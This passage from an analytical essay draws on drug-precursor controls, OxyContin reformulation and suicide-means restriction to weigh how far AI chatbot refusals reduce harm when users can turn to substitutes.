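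Alpert and colleagues think the new OxyContin pill might eventually save lives, because someone who never starts misusing the drug has less reason to look for heroin. But Evans and colleagues roughly estimate that it would prevent only about 120 deaths a year in the long run.

### Methamphetamine ingredients

In mid-1995, the US government disrupted the supply of chemicals that illegal manufacturers used to make methamphetamine. *The War on Drugs* (Dobkin and Nicosia, 2009) found that the drug's price tripled and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by 50%, and methamphetamine use among people arrested fell by 55%.

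The price returned to normal within four months. Purity, hospital admissions and arrests returned close to their earlier levels within 18 months, as manufacturers found new sources. Even so, a temporary restriction can prevent a lot of harm. If admissions halved immediately and then recovered steadily over 18 months, the disruption prevented about four and a half months' worth of admissions at the normal rate.

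However, Dobkin and Nicosia found no evidence that property or violent crime fell substantially, even at the height of the shortage. A switch to other drugs is unlikely to explain this, because hospital admissions for cannabis, heroin and cocaine didn't change. Methamphetamine may not have caused much of the crime that its users committed, in which case even a permanent shortage would not have reduced crime much. But some users may also have stolen more to pay the higher price, which would have offset a real reduction in crime.

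Researchers disagree somewhat about the size and cause of the disruption. Before Dobkin and Nicosia's study, Reuter and Caulkins (2003), in *Does precursor regulation make a difference?*, compared several kinds of evidence and found no price increase in 1995. They describe the data as noisy, so an increase that lasted only four months would be easy to miss. Their other evidence is more consistent with a real shortage. In San Diego, for example, the share of arrested men who tested positive for methamphetamine fell from 41% in 1994 to 29% in 1996.

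A federal law that tightened control of the same chemicals also took effect in August 1995. Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray (2025), in *Does Regulating Drug Precursors Affect Illicit Drug Markets?*, reviewed 37 measures against drug ingredients and judged 14 of them effective. They count the law and the government's action against suppliers as separate successes, with falls of 48% and 50% in Californian hospital admissions. These are probably two estimates of the same fall, so the evidence can't show which measure caused it.

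### Why some harm moved or returned

How long a person's intent lasts is part of the explanation. Knipe and colleagues note that most self-poisoning in Asia is impulsive, and that restricting access works especially well for impulsive acts. If the method someone has in mind isn't available during a crisis, the crisis may pass before they find another. Addiction, by contrast, can last for years, so a person who can't get OxyContin this week will probably still want an opioid next week.

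People's willingness to use a substitute also matters. Clarke and Mayhew argue that people choose suicide partly because they have a method that is neither too difficult nor too repugnant. These people may be unwilling to use another method, even if it is easy to obtain. Heroin was a much closer substitute for OxyContin because both are opioids, and it was cheap.

Drugs also have sellers who profit from replacing whatever the government removes, whereas nobody made money by bringing carbon monoxide back into British homes. When methamphetamine became scarce, manufacturers had a strong reason to find other ingredients, and when OxyContin became harder to misuse, heroin dealers were already in business. The best evidence for this explanation is that Evans and colleagues found the same restriction had worse results in states with larger heroin markets.

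Later restrictions on methamphetamine ingredients also show the importance of supply. Between 2004 and 2006, US states limited sales of cold medicines used to make the drug. Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013), in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?*, estimate that this cut the number of methamphetamine laboratories by 36%. But drug use didn't detectably change, according to Giommoni and colleagues' summary. Another study in the review found that imports from Mexico offset 62% to 83% of the effect these laws would otherwise have had on prices.

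A 2006 rule on a chemical used to make cocaine had a much longer-lasting effect. The number of Americans who had used cocaine in the past month fell by 29%, with little or no recovery in the following years. Giommoni and colleagues suggest this rule worked so well because it covered a substitute for a chemical that the government had already restricted.

### What carries over to AI answers

An AI company that counts only harm involving its own chatbot would miss harm from people who switched to other means, just as a health ministry that counted only OxyContin deaths would have missed the rise in heroin deaths.

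The danger of the substitute matters for chatbots too. After a refusal, one user may turn to a search engine that gives less help, as people in Sri Lanka may have turned to less toxic pesticides. Another may move to an unmonitored model that encourages violent plans, which is closer to the switch to heroin. A few users of the second kind could cancel the benefit of refusing many others.

Heroin dealers stay in business because people buy heroin. A market also supplies substitutes for a restricted chatbot, but it doesn't depend on people with harmful intent. Companies build rival chatbots for students, programmers and office workers, so these will be available to attackers even if no attacker ever pays for one.

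The comparison is weaker for information, because people can copy it. A household can't store last year's gas, and stocks of a banned pesticide eventually run out, but a person can keep a saved answer indefinitely and post it for thousands of others. With an open-weight model, people can also copy the model itself.

A restriction can still be useful when people share ways around it. People shared ways to defeat the new OxyContin pill on websites, but misuse still fell by about 40%. Alpert and colleagues cite research suggesting that these methods took too much time and effort for most users. Similarly, the novices in the laboratory trial could all use the internet, but few completed the work. A restriction on AI may therefore reduce harm more by withholding sustained help with a difficult task than by withholding a fact that fits in one paragraph.

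Restrictions on AI will also be harder to evaluate from national statistics. Gas accounted for 40% of suicides in England and Wales, so the effect of removing it was easy to see in the total. If a country has 100 serious attacks a year and a chatbot's answer is necessary for three of them, a perfect block would lower the total to 97, too small a change to distinguish from ordinary variation.

The restrictions also differ in how they affect harmless users. The new gas still heated British homes, and the new OxyContin still relieved pain. In Sri Lanka, rice yields rose over the period that Knipe and colleagues studied. But when a chatbot refuses a prompt, harmless users lose the answer too.

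Most importantly, someone planning an attack has more time to find a substitute than someone acting on impulse. The Tumbler Ridge attacker had about eight months between OpenAI's ban and the shooting, which was more than enough time to find another chatbot. Restrictions can still help when intent lasts, since the methamphetamine shortage halved hospital admissions among people who were often addicted. But that shortage affected nearly every seller at once, while a refusal by one company leaves other companies' chatbots available.

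Chatbots also talk with people who are thinking about suicide. Because a suicidal crisis may be brief, refusing to describe methods and offering help is more like removing carbon monoxide from gas than refusing to help plan an attack is. But it would probably have a smaller effect than the change to British gas, which removed the means of suicide itself from people's homes.
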